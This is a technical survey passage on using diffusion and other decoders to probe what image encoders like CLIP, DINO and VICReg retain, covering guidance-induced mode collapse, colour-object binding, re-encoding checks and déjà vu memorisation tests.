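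Under the idealised density, an attribute about which the embedding carries no information would keep its natural spread. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that real guidance does not preserve this spread. They chose text prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in either of two colours. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at each weight and had a vision-language model sort them. The split became lopsided as γ increased.

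The favoured version was the one the diffusion model generates when the coarse structure of the starting noise is set to zero. Pfrommer and colleagues derived this from a simplified model in which the pictures for a given condition form several clusters and the pictures without a condition form one. In this simplified model, guidance pushes the clusters apart and makes pictures near the zero-noise picture more likely. It also predicts that the second effect is limited, and in the experiments some pictures of the other version still appeared at high guidance weights.

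Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, showed that strong guidance in the early, noisy steps pulls samples towards the average for the condition, so fewer reach the less common alternatives. Strong guidance in the late steps preserves those alternatives but gives pictures of the same kind nearly identical fine details. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) identifies a term missing from the standard formula, which would push samples apart and is needed to sample from the idealised density.

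These studies mostly used text prompts or class labels as conditions, but the formula is the same for image embeddings, so the findings probably apply to them too. Samples meant to test what an encoder discards should use γ = 1, even if the pictures are less attractive.

### Which colour belongs to which object

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube and a red sphere. An embedding can distinguish the two pictures only if it encodes which colour goes with which object. Researchers call this attribute binding.

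Ramesh and colleagues found unCLIP worse than GLIDE at drawing "a red cube on top of a blue cube". The text encoder or the prior could have caused that failure, because the embedding was generated from a caption. Their reconstructions of existing pictures are better evidence because they start from an image's own embedding. In two examples the decoder mixed up the colours of two objects, and in a third it did not reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes. Ramesh and colleagues suggested that CLIP's embedding does not explicitly bind attributes to objects.

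They offered a similar explanation for why unCLIP produced garbled text when asked for a sign reading "deep learning". The embedding is only one possible cause. The text encoder breaks captions into chunks that hide the spelling of words, and a 64×64 image has few pixels for each letter. The apple test also shows that the embedding contains some information about written words, because "iPod" and "pizza" changed CLIP's answer in different ways.

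Probes lead to a very different conclusion about binding. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) first tested whether CLIP could choose between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured shapes, CLIP was right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained linear probes on the image embeddings alone, one per type of object, to name that object's colour in scenes with two objects. The probes were right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colours.

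A probe could beat 12% just by knowing which two colours are present and picking one. To measure how much this helps, Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to record the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on its embeddings scored 66%, far below 96%. For CLIP, accuracy fell to around 60% in scenes with many objects, so binding becomes harder to decode as objects are added.

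They also tested whether a classifier could detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The sphere's colour and shape each occur elsewhere in the scene, so only their combination distinguishes it. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects. They then applied one trained linear map to the text embeddings and left CLIP itself unchanged. Accuracy on the caption test rose from 58% to 95% on held-out CLEVR scenes, which shows that the image embeddings already contained the pairing of colour and shape, in a form that CLIP's own text embeddings did not match.

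Probes can also mislead. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports that colour probes applied to greyscale pictures often return the object's usual colour, much as the fruit encoder's embedding would. This doesn't explain the results on CLEVR, where a cube has no usual colour. An untrained network can also preserve a lot of information. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), probes identified colour-and-shape combinations with 71% accuracy from an image encoder with random weights, compared with 96% from CLIP. Whether training put the information there doesn't matter for the question of what the embedding contains.

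The samples therefore conflict with the probe results if we take the mixed-up colours as evidence that CLIP lost the pairing. The comparison isn't exact, because Ramesh and colleagues used a different CLIP model and showed only three difficult pictures, while Koishigarina and colleagues probed embeddings of simple synthetic scenes. But a decoder that used everything in embeddings like those would rarely swap the colours of two objects. More likely, unCLIP's decoder did not learn to use the pairing.

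Uselis and colleagues provide a possible reason. They found that the embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. If each object's vector were just a colour vector plus a shape vector, swapping the colours would leave the sum unchanged. Sums of colour and shape vectors explained up to 71% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, and sums of whole-object vectors explained up to 84%. So most of the embedding stays the same when the colours are swapped, and a comparatively small remainder encodes which colour belongs to which shape.

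That remainder also follows no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained networks to predict the embedding from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene, then tested them on combinations absent from training. Probes could usually recover the individual colours and shapes from the predicted embeddings, but for image encoders they identified whole objects less than 20% of the time. A decoder may face the same difficulty in reverse and have to learn each combination separately. It would then do well on familiar pairings, such as red tomatoes and green leaves, and badly on less familiar ones, such as coloured cubes.

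A single vector can encode which attributes belong to which object. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on many combinations, and the models generalised to new ones, apparently by multiplying colour and shape information instead of adding it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) finds a related structure in DINOv2's summary vector. Probes that multiply pairs of the vector's entries recovered which colour went with which shape almost as well as a deep network did, including in scenes with new sets of objects. Comparing a decoder for DINOv2 with unCLIP would therefore be informative.

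### Retraining CLIP through its decoder

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, used a decoder to change CLIP's image encoder. They started from Stable unCLIP, an open-source counterpart of unCLIP, and left its text input empty so the caption could not influence the result. They then froze the decoder and adjusted the encoder to reduce the decoder's denoising error.

With the same starting noise, images decoded from the original encoder's embeddings often lost an object's orientation or position, while those from the adjusted encoder's embeddings preserved it. Only the encoder had changed, so the difference must come from the embedding, and the decoder was able to draw the right orientation. The original embedding may have lacked the orientation or held it in a form the decoder did not use. This comparison cannot distinguish the two, because the adjustment would fix either problem.

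The denoising error fell by only about half a percent, from 0.3396 to 0.3378, but the score on a benchmark of picture pairs that CLIP tends to confuse rose from 19.3% to 32.6%. Details that matter a great deal for recognition can evidently have very little effect on a decoder's training loss.

Better reconstructions did not always bring better recognition. When Li and colleagues also adjusted the decoder, the error fell slightly further but the score dropped to 27.4%. Their pictures showed improved orientation, but the smallest CLIP model they tested went from 2 correct pairs out of 15 to none in the benchmark's orientation category. Fifteen pairs is a small sample. The benchmark also requires matching pictures to captions, so the image embedding may have gained information about orientation that comparison with text embeddings misses, just as CLIP's caption matching missed colour pairings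 that the image embedding held.

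## Whether the samples match the embedding they were made from

When unCLIP's decoder swaps the colours of two objects, the resulting picture may no longer have the embedding it was generated from. The re-encoding check tests for this by passing each generated picture x̃ back through the encoder f and measuring the distance between f(x̃) and the original embedding h. If the distance is large, x̃ lies outside the preimage of h, so its differences from the source photograph are not evidence that the encoder is invariant to them.

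A decoder must pass this check for its samples to support the invariance reading, but passing is not enough. For example, an encoder might give a photograph of a dog and its mirror image the same embedding, h, while the decoder returns an exact copy of the original photograph every time. Each copy re-encodes to exactly h, so the distance is zero. But because none of the samples are mirrored, a viewer would wrongly conclude that the encoder records which way the dog faces.

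### Ranks among 50,000 photographs

The distance between a sample's embedding and its source photograph's is hard to interpret on its own, so Bordes and colleagues compared it with the distances to other photographs. They generated RCDM samples from photographs in ImageNet's validation set, re-encoded the samples, and ranked all 50,000 validation photographs by their distance from each sample in the embedding space. A rank of 1 for the source photograph means that it is closer to the sample than any other.

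The source photograph's mean rank was 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV, 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for the supervised ResNet-50. The mean of 1/rank was at least 0.97 for the self-supervised encoders and 0.69 for the supervised one. A mean of 0.69 implies that the source ranked first for between 38% and 69% of the supervised encoder's samples. The share would be 38% if the source ranked second for all the other samples, and close to 69% if it ranked far down the list for them.

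Bordes and colleagues attribute the supervised result to crowding. Training on labels pulls the embeddings of same-class photographs together, so a small error can leave a sample closer to a different photograph of that class. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a mean rank of 5.65 is compatible with nearly all samples having the right class.

Rank 1 is also less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a sample's embedding lies at distance e from h, another photograph's lies at distance D from h, and θ is the angle between these two directions. The source stays closer to the sample than the other photograph as long as

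e < D / (2 cos θ).

If the error points straight at the other photograph, e must be less than half of D for the sample to have a rank of 1. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and at that angle e could be more than 20 times D. The true limit on e is lower, because real errors aren't random and some of the 50,000 photographs will lie at a less favourable angle. Still, a sample can have a rank of 1 even when several real photographs are closer to h than it is.

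Bordes and colleagues therefore also measured distances, for one photograph embedded with DINO's backbone and one embedded with SimCLR's projector. In both cases, the samples were closer to the original embedding than random validation photographs, photographs of the same class, or the nearest neighbours in the training set. That is a stronger result than a rank of 1, but it covers only one photograph per encoder.

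### Steering a diffusion model towards an embedding

RCDM never measures how close its samples come to h. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that measures this at every step. The decoder needs no training. It uses Stable Diffusion with an empty caption as a general source of realistic pictures, and steers the images towards the target embedding.

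Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed code y, which a separate network D turns into a picture. The procedure starts from a random code and repeats the following steps for t = 1,000 down to 1:

1. Predict the noise ε_θ(yₜ, t) and use it to estimate the clean code, ŷ = [yₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(yₜ, t)] / √ᾱₜ.
2. Turn this code into a picture, encode the picture, and compute the squared distance ‖f(D(ŷ)) − h‖².
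3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to yₜ. Rescale the gradient to the same length as the predicted noise and clip its extreme values, which gives g.
4. Replace the predicted noise with ε_θ(yₜ, t) + 4g and take an ordinary denoising step to yₜ₋₁.
5. Add noise to return to level t, and repeat from the start of the list.

The sampler subtracts predicted noise, so adding the gradient in step 4 moves the code towards a smaller distance. Each of the first five noise levels gets 1,000 rounds, because the picture's layout forms there, and each later level gets eight, for a total of almost 13,000 rounds per picture.

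Shirahama and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They decoded the photographs' embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on labels and from a version of CLIP. They also ran RCDM for the ResNet-50. For comparison, they searched the full collections for the real photograph nearest to each target.

| Picture compared with the target | Mean squared distance, ResNet-50 | Mean squared distance, CLIP |
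|---|---|---|
| Steered decoder, best picture of the run | 8.6 | 0.08 |
| Steered decoder, final picture | 24.4 | 0.25 |
| Nearest real photograph | 70.7 | 1.27 |
| RCDM sample | 277 | not tested |

The two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column make sense. With CLIP, every picture from the steered decoder was closer to its target than the nearest real photograph was. With the ResNet-50, 195 of 200 were. In the other five cases, the nearest photograph belonged to the same ImageNet class as the source.

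### Reconciling the ranks with the distances

RCDM's samples were about twice as far from the target as the nearest real photograph (almost four times as far in squared distance). Differences between the tests explain most of the apparent conflict with the earlier finding that RCDM's samples are closer to the target than any training photograph.

The favourable distances were for DINO and SimCLR, whereas Shirahama and colleagues tested a supervised ResNet-50, the kind of encoder on which RCDM also had its worst rank. A sample can also rank well despite being far from h. By the formula above, if another photograph is half as far from h as the sample is, the sample is still closer to its source than to that photograph when the angle θ is more than about 75 degrees. The ranks were also computed among 50,000 photographs, while the search for nearest neighbours in ImageNet covered more than a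 million, some of which will lie closer to the target.

The choice of photographs matters as well. RCDM was trained on ImageNet, but half the test photographs came from COCO. Three graduate students rated how well each generated picture matched its source, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 4 (acceptable). RCDM averaged 2.40 on ImageNet and 1.86 on COCO, while the steered decoder averaged 2.40 and 2.22. RCDM therefore scored lower only on photographs unlike its training data, though the embeddings of its pictures were much farther from the target than the steered decoder's on both collections.

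This weakens Bordes and colleagues' conclusion, based on RCDM's samples, that the supervised encoder ignores backgrounds, but it doesn't undermine the RCDM results for DINO. If the supervised encoder's samples lay as far from their targets as the ones in the later test, some of the variation may have come from the decoder. In Shirahama and colleagues' examples, the steered decoder kept details that RCDM lost, including trees in a foreground, the dish and bottles on a table, and the red parts of a tarantula's legs. The steered decoder receives only h from the photograph, and such details are unlikely to recur by chance. There are only four such examples, but they suggest that the supervised embedding contains more than RCDM's samples showed. Running both decoders on DINO embeddings of ImageNet photographs would show whether RCDM has the same problem there.

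### What a close match leaves open

The comparison of distances is biased towards the steered decoder, which directly minimises the distance it is scored on. The main result also uses the best picture from each of its runs, which may be an intermediate one, while RCDM had one attempt per photograph. Even so, the steered decoder's final pictures, at a distance of 24.4, were far closer than RCDM's.

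A more serious problem is that many of its pictures don't look natural. On CLIP embeddings the mean rating was about 2.5 out of 4, and the most common rating was "major unrealism but recognisable". One wolf had broken anatomy, and Shirahama and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP is not very sensitive to anatomy. They may be right, but the steering could also be the cause. Before clipping, the steering term in step 4 is four times as long as the noise prediction it corrects, so it can easily push the picture away from anything Stable Diffusion would normally produce. The invariance reading is about natural images, but an unnatural picture with the right embedding is evidence about how the encoder treats all possible pixel patterns.

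The ratings measure resemblance to the source photograph, so a picture loses a point if its background or layout differs from the original. This is a weakness, because if the encoder discards layout, a perfect decoder would produce many pictures with different layouts and get a low score.

The steered decoder also doesn't produce pictures in the right proportions. Sampling from p(x|h) would require the steering at each step to depend on how strongly the current picture conflicts with h. Step 3 removes this information by giving the gradient a fixed length. Different runs therefore give different members of the preimage at best, and the share of runs that show a red car is weak evidence of how common red cars are in it. When Shirahama and colleagues repeated all 200 CLIP runs, the average distance hardly changed, which shows that the quality of the match is stable but doesn't show that the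 pictures vary in the right proportions.

Each picture also takes about 2.5 hours to generate on one graphics card. At that rate, it would take about six days to draw 59 samples for a single photograph, enough to bring the upper limit on the probability of an unseen alternative below 5%.

A different encoder can provide a more independent check. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained diffusion decoders for a ResNet-50 and two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, then showed each decoder's pictures to all three. For pictures made from ConvNeXt's features, each classifier's top prediction was compared with its own prediction for the original photograph. The two matched 76% of the time for ConvNeXt, 72% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for SwinV2, so the matches were not merely due to a quirk of ConvNeXt. This method works for an object's class because all three networks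 record it. It would be unfair for an attribute that only the second encoder keeps, because even a perfect sample should fail.

The same experiments show why the choice of vectors to compare matters. For each classifier, Neukirch and colleagues trained one decoder on the full grid of features, which gave the results above, and another on only the average over the grid. With the average, the cosine similarity between the feature grids of the original and generated pictures fell from 0.40–0.61 to 0.09–0.18. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since many grids have the same average. But the ResNet-50 predicts the class from the average alone, so a picture with the right average must get the same prediction as the original. Only 22% did, compared with 63% for pictures made from the full grid. The decoder that received the average therefore failed to match even the vector it was given, so the variety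 in its pictures is weak evidence about what averaging discards.

Re-encoding can also help show when no natural image has the target embedding. Shirahama and colleagues gave their decoder the CLIP embeddings of captions instead of photographs. Even after they rescaled these embeddings to the usual length for photographs, the mean squared distance was 2.48, about 30 times the figure for photograph embeddings. The generated pictures barely resembled what the captions described, although their cosine similarity to the caption embeddings was 0.65, compared with 0.25 for the captions' original photographs. The decoder produced reasonable pictures from photograph embeddings that were 20% too long or too short, so the caption embeddings probably lie in a region that photograph embeddings don't reach.

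### IC-GAN and Deep Image Prior

IC-GAN is designed to produce a looser match. Dosovitskiy and Brox had noted in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) that training data contain only one image per embedding, which makes it hard to learn to sample several. In *Instance-Conditioned GAN* (2021), Casanova, Careil and colleagues got around this by grouping each photograph with its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space. A generator receives the photograph's embedding and random noise, while a second network learns to tell the generator's images from real members of the group.

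Casanova and colleagues compare k to the bandwidth in kernel density estimation, which controls how widely a smooth curve spreads around each data point. They used k = 50 for ImageNet. With k = 5 the pictures were less varied, and with k = 500 the learned distributions were smoother. If we took variation among the pictures to show what the encoder discards, it would seem to discard more as k rose, even though it hadn't changed. When Bordes and colleagues gave IC-GAN and RCDM the same SwAV embedding, IC-GAN's samples were more varied than RCDM's, and their embeddings were farther from the target.

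Methods based on a deep image prior have the opposite aim. They search for one picture that matches the embedding as closely as possible. In *Deep Image Prior* (2017), an untrained convolutional network replaced the hand-made penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi had used to keep their reconstructions natural. The network g_θ receives fixed noise z₀, and the search adjusts its weights θ to minimise

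‖f(g_θ(z₀)) − f(x)‖².

No photographs are involved apart from x. The structure of the network alone makes smooth, coherent pictures easier to produce than pixel noise.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?*, applied this to the last feature grids of SimCLR, two similar self-supervised encoders and a supervised one. They recovered whole scenes from the self-supervised features, with objects at the right size and in the right place, but large regions were missing from the supervised reconstructions. All the self-supervised reconstructions had inaccurate hues, which Zhao and colleagues attributed partly to the colour changes used in training. RCDM's samples from SimCLR's backbone, by contrast, kept the background colours.

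The search may have stopped too early to get the hues right, as the pixel search on AlexNet probably did. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020), which used the same protocol on more encoders, stopped after 3,000 steps. Publishing the final distance for each reconstruction, along with the distance that a change of hue produces, would show whether the search stopped too early.

### How close is close enough

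Some images can be recovered even from embeddings with very large errors. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the features of 64 photographs and tried to recover the photographs with a deep image prior. They measured the noise level as one minus the correlation between the original and noisy features. For each layer of VGG19, they recorded the highest noise level that still allowed a near-perfect reconstruction, defined as a correlation above 0.9 with the original pixels.

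| Where they added the noise | Largest tolerable disturbance | Noise variance relative to the features' variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with no encoder | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| First layer of block 1 | 0.81 | 27 |
| First layer of block 3 | 0.73 | 13 |
| First layer of block 4 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| First layer of block 5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The last column is calculated from their formula for the noise, in which a disturbance c requires a variance ratio of 1/(1 − c)² − 1. In block 3, the noise can have 13 times the variance of the features. The row for pixels shows how much noise the deep image prior removes without help from VGG19, so only the results for the early blocks clearly reflect the encoder. Tolerance in the later blocks also varied greatly between photographs. In block 5, its standard deviation was 0.17, larger than the mean, so no single threshold would suit every picture.

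This doesn't show that a sample can lie this far from h and still count as a match. Random noise mostly pushes the features in directions that no change to a picture would produce, and that part doesn't affect the search. The embedding of a generated picture comes from an actual picture, so its whole distance from h reflects differences the encoder registers between two pictures. The results of Onoo and colleagues are more relevant to a decoder's input, since they suggest that distorted features could often still give a decoder enough information to draw the right picture. It is unknown whether this holds for the pooled vectors that RCDM uses, because Onoo and colleagues didn't test any pooled vectors and tolerance was low in the deepest layers.

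A better threshold depends on the attribute being tested. Suppose that recolouring a car moves its ResNet-50 embedding by a squared distance of 40. RCDM's samples are at a squared distance of 277 from the original embedding, so they could show cars of every colour even if the embedding specifies the colour, because a wrong colour would account for only a small part of the error. The steered decoder's pictures are at 8.6, so a picture could have the wrong colour only if something else in it offset the colour's effect on the embedding. If natural-looking pictures with such small errors still varied in colour, the embedding would not determine the colour at that precision.

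Bordes and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their two figures on distance. Alongside the real photographs, they included mirrored, cropped, recoloured and greyscale copies of the source, and describe the samples as much closer to the source than the other images were. For the photograph embedded with DINO, RCDM's errors were therefore smaller than the effect of turning the photograph grey.

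## Exchanging the decoder or the encoder to find the source of variation

If an attribute varies across samples, either the encoder discarded it or the decoder failed to use it. A single encoder-decoder pair can't show which, but replacing only one of the two can. The comparison of RCDM with the steered decoder was a rough test of this kind, because the two decoders share an encoder but differ in almost everything else. In an appendix, Bordes and colleagues ran a more controlled test by changing only the decoder's training images.

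### One encoder with two decoders

When RCDM decoded DINO embeddings of pictures unlike the ImageNet photographs it was trained on (microscope images, sketches, cartoons and a satellite picture of Earth), it generated pictures that shared features with the originals. It had more trouble with segmentation masks from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. These masks consist of flat coloured patches, because the colour of each pixel stands for the kind of thing it shows, such as road, car or pedestrian.

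Bordes and colleagues then trained a second RCDM on Cityscapes masks, leaving the DINO encoder unchanged, and it reproduced the masks almost exactly. The embeddings therefore already contained the detail missing from the earlier reconstructions. Under the invariance reading, those poor reconstructions would have meant that DINO discards much of what is in a mask. That conclusion would have been false, but easy to believe, because DINO had trained only on ImageNet and its training had never required it to tell one mask from another.

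A decoder gets information about a particular mask only through h. If any decoder recovers an attribute, the encoder must have kept it, but the encoder may also have kept attributes that every tested decoder fails to recover.

Some of what the second decoder gets right can come from its training rather than from h. Nearly every street scene has road at the bottom, and a decoder trained on street scenes would put it there whatever h was. h has to supply only what distinguishes one mask from another. If the decoder had memorised 4,096 training masks and the test mask was one of them, 12 bits would be enough to identify it. Testing the decoder on masks from a city absent from its training data would rule this out.

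The ImageNet decoder may not have been badly trained, either. It learns to sample from p(x|h), where x is an ImageNet-like image, and no such image may have the same embedding as a segmentation mask. If so, the decoder cannot generate a correct image, and re-encoding its samples should give embeddings that differ from the mask's.

Bordes and colleagues recommend training or fine-tuning RCDM on whatever data set one wants to study. This matters most when someone applies a ready-made ImageNet decoder to X-rays or satellite pictures, and less for RCDM's main results, which started from ImageNet photographs. The drawback is that a decoder trained on a narrow set of pictures can fill in more of the picture by itself.

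### An encoder with random weights

The opposite exchange keeps the decoder's design and training data and replaces the encoder. The simplest replacement is an untrained network. Bordes and colleagues decoded the satellite picture of Earth from the embeddings of three ResNet-50s, one with random weights, one trained on labels and one trained with DINO. They published samples from all three but did not describe or measure those from the untrained network, so readers can compare them only by eye.

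Comparing DINO with an untrained network shows what self-supervised training contributed. Random filters respond differently to different colours and textures, and averaging over positions keeps the overall amount of each. We therefore expect samples from the untrained network to follow the picture's colours better than its layout. If samples from both networks preserve an attribute, training may not be the reason DINO preserves it.

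The baseline would be particularly useful for the parrot that decoded as vehicles after one epoch of VICReg training. A decoder for the same network at epoch zero would show whether the colour information in the parrot's embedding came from that first epoch or was already there before training.

A decoder may produce poor samples from an untrained encoder's embeddings even if those embeddings retain information about the image. Deep networks with random weights often map very different images to nearly the same vector, and the remaining differences may be too small for a decoder to learn to use.

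### Two encoders trained on different photographs

Exchanging encoders can also reveal information in an embedding that was not in the input image. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) cropped photographs to leave only background, such as a patch of water, and tested whether the embedding of the crop reveals the object outside it. An encoder can learn this association during self-supervised learning (SSL) because one random crop of a photograph may show only water and another a black swan, and the loss is lower when the two crops have similar embeddings.

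If the embedding of the water does point to a black swan, the encoder may have learned a correlation, for example that water often surrounds waterbirds. Or it may have memorised that this particular patch of water belongs with a black swan. Testing a single encoder isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so Meehan and colleagues trained two with the same method on different photographs.

Sets A and B have no photographs in common and come from the 456,567 ImageNet training photographs in which a box marks the object's position. One encoder trained on A and the other on B. When the training sets were larger, they also included photographs without boxes. The two encoders may have shared some of these, but the test uses only photographs that just one of them trained on. A third set, X, contains 500,000 labelled photographs that neither encoder trained on.

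The test for one photograph from A runs as follows:

1. Take the largest crop that doesn't overlap any box, and skip the photograph if the crop is smaller than 100×100 pixels.
2. Embed the crop with the projector of the encoder trained on A.
3. Find the 100 photographs in X whose embeddings are nearest.
4. Take the most common label among them as the guess for the missing object.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the encoder trained on B.

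The photograph is not in B, so the accuracy of the encoder trained on B shows how much can be inferred from correlation alone. Any extra accuracy from the encoder trained on A indicates memorisation. Meehan and colleagues then swapped the roles of A and B and averaged the results.

For the 1% of crops whose neighbours agreed most, the VICReg encoder trained on the photographs identified the missing object correctly nearly 95% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Some of these cases are easy, such as a basketball player whose ball lies outside the crop, so the figure alone does not measure memorisation. The reference encoder was also well above chance, but far less accurate.

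Meehan and colleagues therefore defined a "déjà vu score" as the difference between the two encoders' accuracies, each measured on the 20% of crops where that encoder is most confident. With 300,000 training photographs, VICReg's score rose from under 10% after 250 epochs to over 30% after 1,000. The gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training photographs and on new ones, which is the usual check for overfitting, hardly changed over the same period.

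Meehan and colleagues also counted individual photographs. After 1,000 epochs, for more than 15% of the photographs, only the encoder trained on the photograph correctly identified the object. For under 5%, only the other encoder did. Without memorisation, the two encoders would be interchangeable and these shares would be equal, so the researchers attributed up to 5% to chance and concluded that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. This works as an estimate for the whole set, but it does not show which photographs the encoder memorised, because any photograph in the first group could have been a lucky guess.

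Two crops from photographs of dams illustrate the difference. One includes part of a concrete structure, and both encoders (here trained with SimCLR) place it near other dams. The other shows only water. The reference encoder places it near sea turtles and submarines, while the encoder trained on the photograph still places it near dams.

Some of the memorised information is finer than ImageNet's labels. Given a background crop from a photograph of a badger, a VICReg encoder retrieved badgers of the same species as the one in the photograph, European or American, although ImageNet has a single label for both. Meehan and colleagues found this example by manually searching the photographs with the most confident guesses, so it shows that such memorisation occurs but not how often.

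### What the decoder received

Meehan and colleagues show a black swan reconstructed from a crop of water. They used the projector to find the crop's five nearest neighbours in X, averaged the backbone embeddings of these five photographs, and gave the average to RCDM. The decoder never received the crop's own embedding, although the reconstruction is easy to mistake for a decoding of it.

The samples are therefore evidence about the neighbours. If all the samples show a black swan, it is probably because the five neighbouring photographs do. The crop influences the result only by determining which five photographs the search returns, and a choice of five from 500,000 can convey at most about 88 bits. That is ample for a class, a species or a direction, but any finer resemblance to the training photograph must come from what it shares with the neighbours and the decoder's other training pictures.

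The invariance reading fails for these samples whether an attribute stays fixed or varies. An attribute can stay fixed because the neighbours share it, even if the crop's embedding doesn't specify it, or vary because the five neighbours differ, even if the crop's embedding does specify it. The average of five embeddings, like the embeddings with masked dimensions, also may not be the embedding of any photograph.

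The comparison of encoders is still valid because both go through the same retrieval. If the same crop leads to dams with one encoder and to sea turtles with the other, the difference comes from the encoders. The black swan is a weaker example. The published comparison is with a background crop from a photograph the encoder had not seen, from which RCDM generated a different kind of waterbird. This changes the photograph instead of the encoder, so the second crop may have contained fewer clues. The evidence comes from the nearest-neighbour results, and RCDM mainly makes them easier to see.

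### Memorisation as extra invariance

For VICReg, nearly all memorisation occurs in the last two layers of the projector, and the memorisation score is close to zero at the backbone. This is consistent with the finding that the projector discards more than the backbone. Training rewards the projector for giving the same embedding to crops of the water and the swan in one photograph, and memorising the photograph is one way to do this. Memorisation makes the projector more invariant to cropping for photographs it trained on than for new ones.

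A test of invariance should start from photographs that neither the decoder nor the encoder was trained on, because samples from training photographs could make a projector look more invariant than it is in general. The RCDM samples generated from ImageNet's validation set meet this condition.

Using the backbone reduces the problem but does not always remove it. SimCLR's backbone memorised about as much as its projector, and Meehan and colleagues could still retrieve images of dams from crops of water with the backbone alone. They suggest this is because SimCLR's projector has fewer layers than VICReg's.

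Memorisation also varies greatly with the training method. VICReg and Barlow Twins scored 30% or more, while DINO, SimCLR, BYOL and a supervised network scored between 8% and 15%. Linear probe results on the backbones were much closer together. In VICReg, changing the weight of the loss term that pulls matching crops together changed the memorisation score a lot but barely changed the probe results. The recommended weight was near the worst value for memorisation.

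### Later measurements with other references

The two-encoder test needs a second encoder trained on separate data, which rules it out for most released models. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced the reference encoder with a classifier trained to guess the object from the background. The classifier is trained on photographs that aren't in the test, so it can use correlations between backgrounds and objects but can't rely on memory of the test photographs.

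On the whole data set, the new test gave VICReg and Barlow Twins about the same scores as the old test. Kokhlikyan and colleagues then applied the new test to the released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, which were trained on all of ImageNet, and found that they memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 photographs. This makes memorisation less of a concern for RCDM's results, which came mostly from released encoders.

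Results for individual photographs depend heavily on the choice of reference. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared three encoders and three classifiers as references and found that the six agreed on only about 40% of photographs. They warn that a classifier can overestimate memorisation. If it misses a correlation that an encoder of the target's kind would have found, the test counts that correlation as memory. A second encoder differs from the target only in its training photographs and the randomness of training, whereas a classifier also differs in the task it learned.

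In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) extended the test to CLIP, again using a second encoder for comparison. They embedded the caption of a training photograph, retrieved the nearest pictures from a public collection, and counted how many objects these shared with the photograph. A caption rarely lists everything in a picture. If the encoder that trained on the photograph retrieves pictures with more of the unlisted objects than the second encoder does, it has memorised something about that photograph.

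Memorisation fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, although a few pairs remained strongly memorised. By contrast, VICReg's score was about the same for 100,000 photographs as for 500,000. The ranges and training methods differ, so both results may be right. Jayaraman and colleagues also measured the share of training pairs on which the target's retrieved objects were more accurate than the reference's, minus the share on which they were less accurate. For a model trained on 10 million pairs, hiding 30% of the caption words during training reduced this difference from 9.1% to 3.4% and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

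*Captured by Captions* (2025) criticizes this test for counting only objects and ignoring information such as spatial relations. Its own measure works directly on the model's embeddings.

Different measures can also rank encoders differently. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compares the déjà vu test with a score for each training photograph. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, the déjà vu test showed much more memorisation than for other methods, while the other score showed less. The proposed explanation is that filling in patches creates strong links between fragments of background and the object. But a reference encoder trained in the same way should also learn any link that holds in general, so subtracting its result should remove that link's effect. The explanation therefore works only if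 the links are specific to the training photographs, in which case the déjà vu test correctly counts them as memorisation.

### Several encoders with several decoders

Bordes and colleagues came close to a full exchange when they compared RCDM with a deep image prior. They applied both methods to four embeddings of each of two images, a photograph of a dog and the picture of Earth. The embeddings came from the untrained ResNet-50, the supervised ResNet-50, DINO's backbone and DINO's projector. But they compared the results only by eye.

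A larger version of the experiment would pair every encoder with every decoder and measure the same attribute for each pair. In an invented example, the attribute is the colour of a car, and each cell of the results table gives the share of samples in which the colour matches the original photograph.

| Embedding given to the decoder | Decoder 1 | Decoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder P, original photograph | 95% | 95% |
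| Encoder Q, original photograph | 25% | 90% |
| Encoder Q, a different photograph | 25% | 30% |

With only the first decoder, we would conclude that encoder Q discards colour, since the samples match no better than samples made from a different photograph. The second decoder shows that Q does not discard colour. The bottom row shows that this decoder is not simply producing a common colour regardless of the embedding. If that row were also 90%, we could not infer anything about Q from the match.

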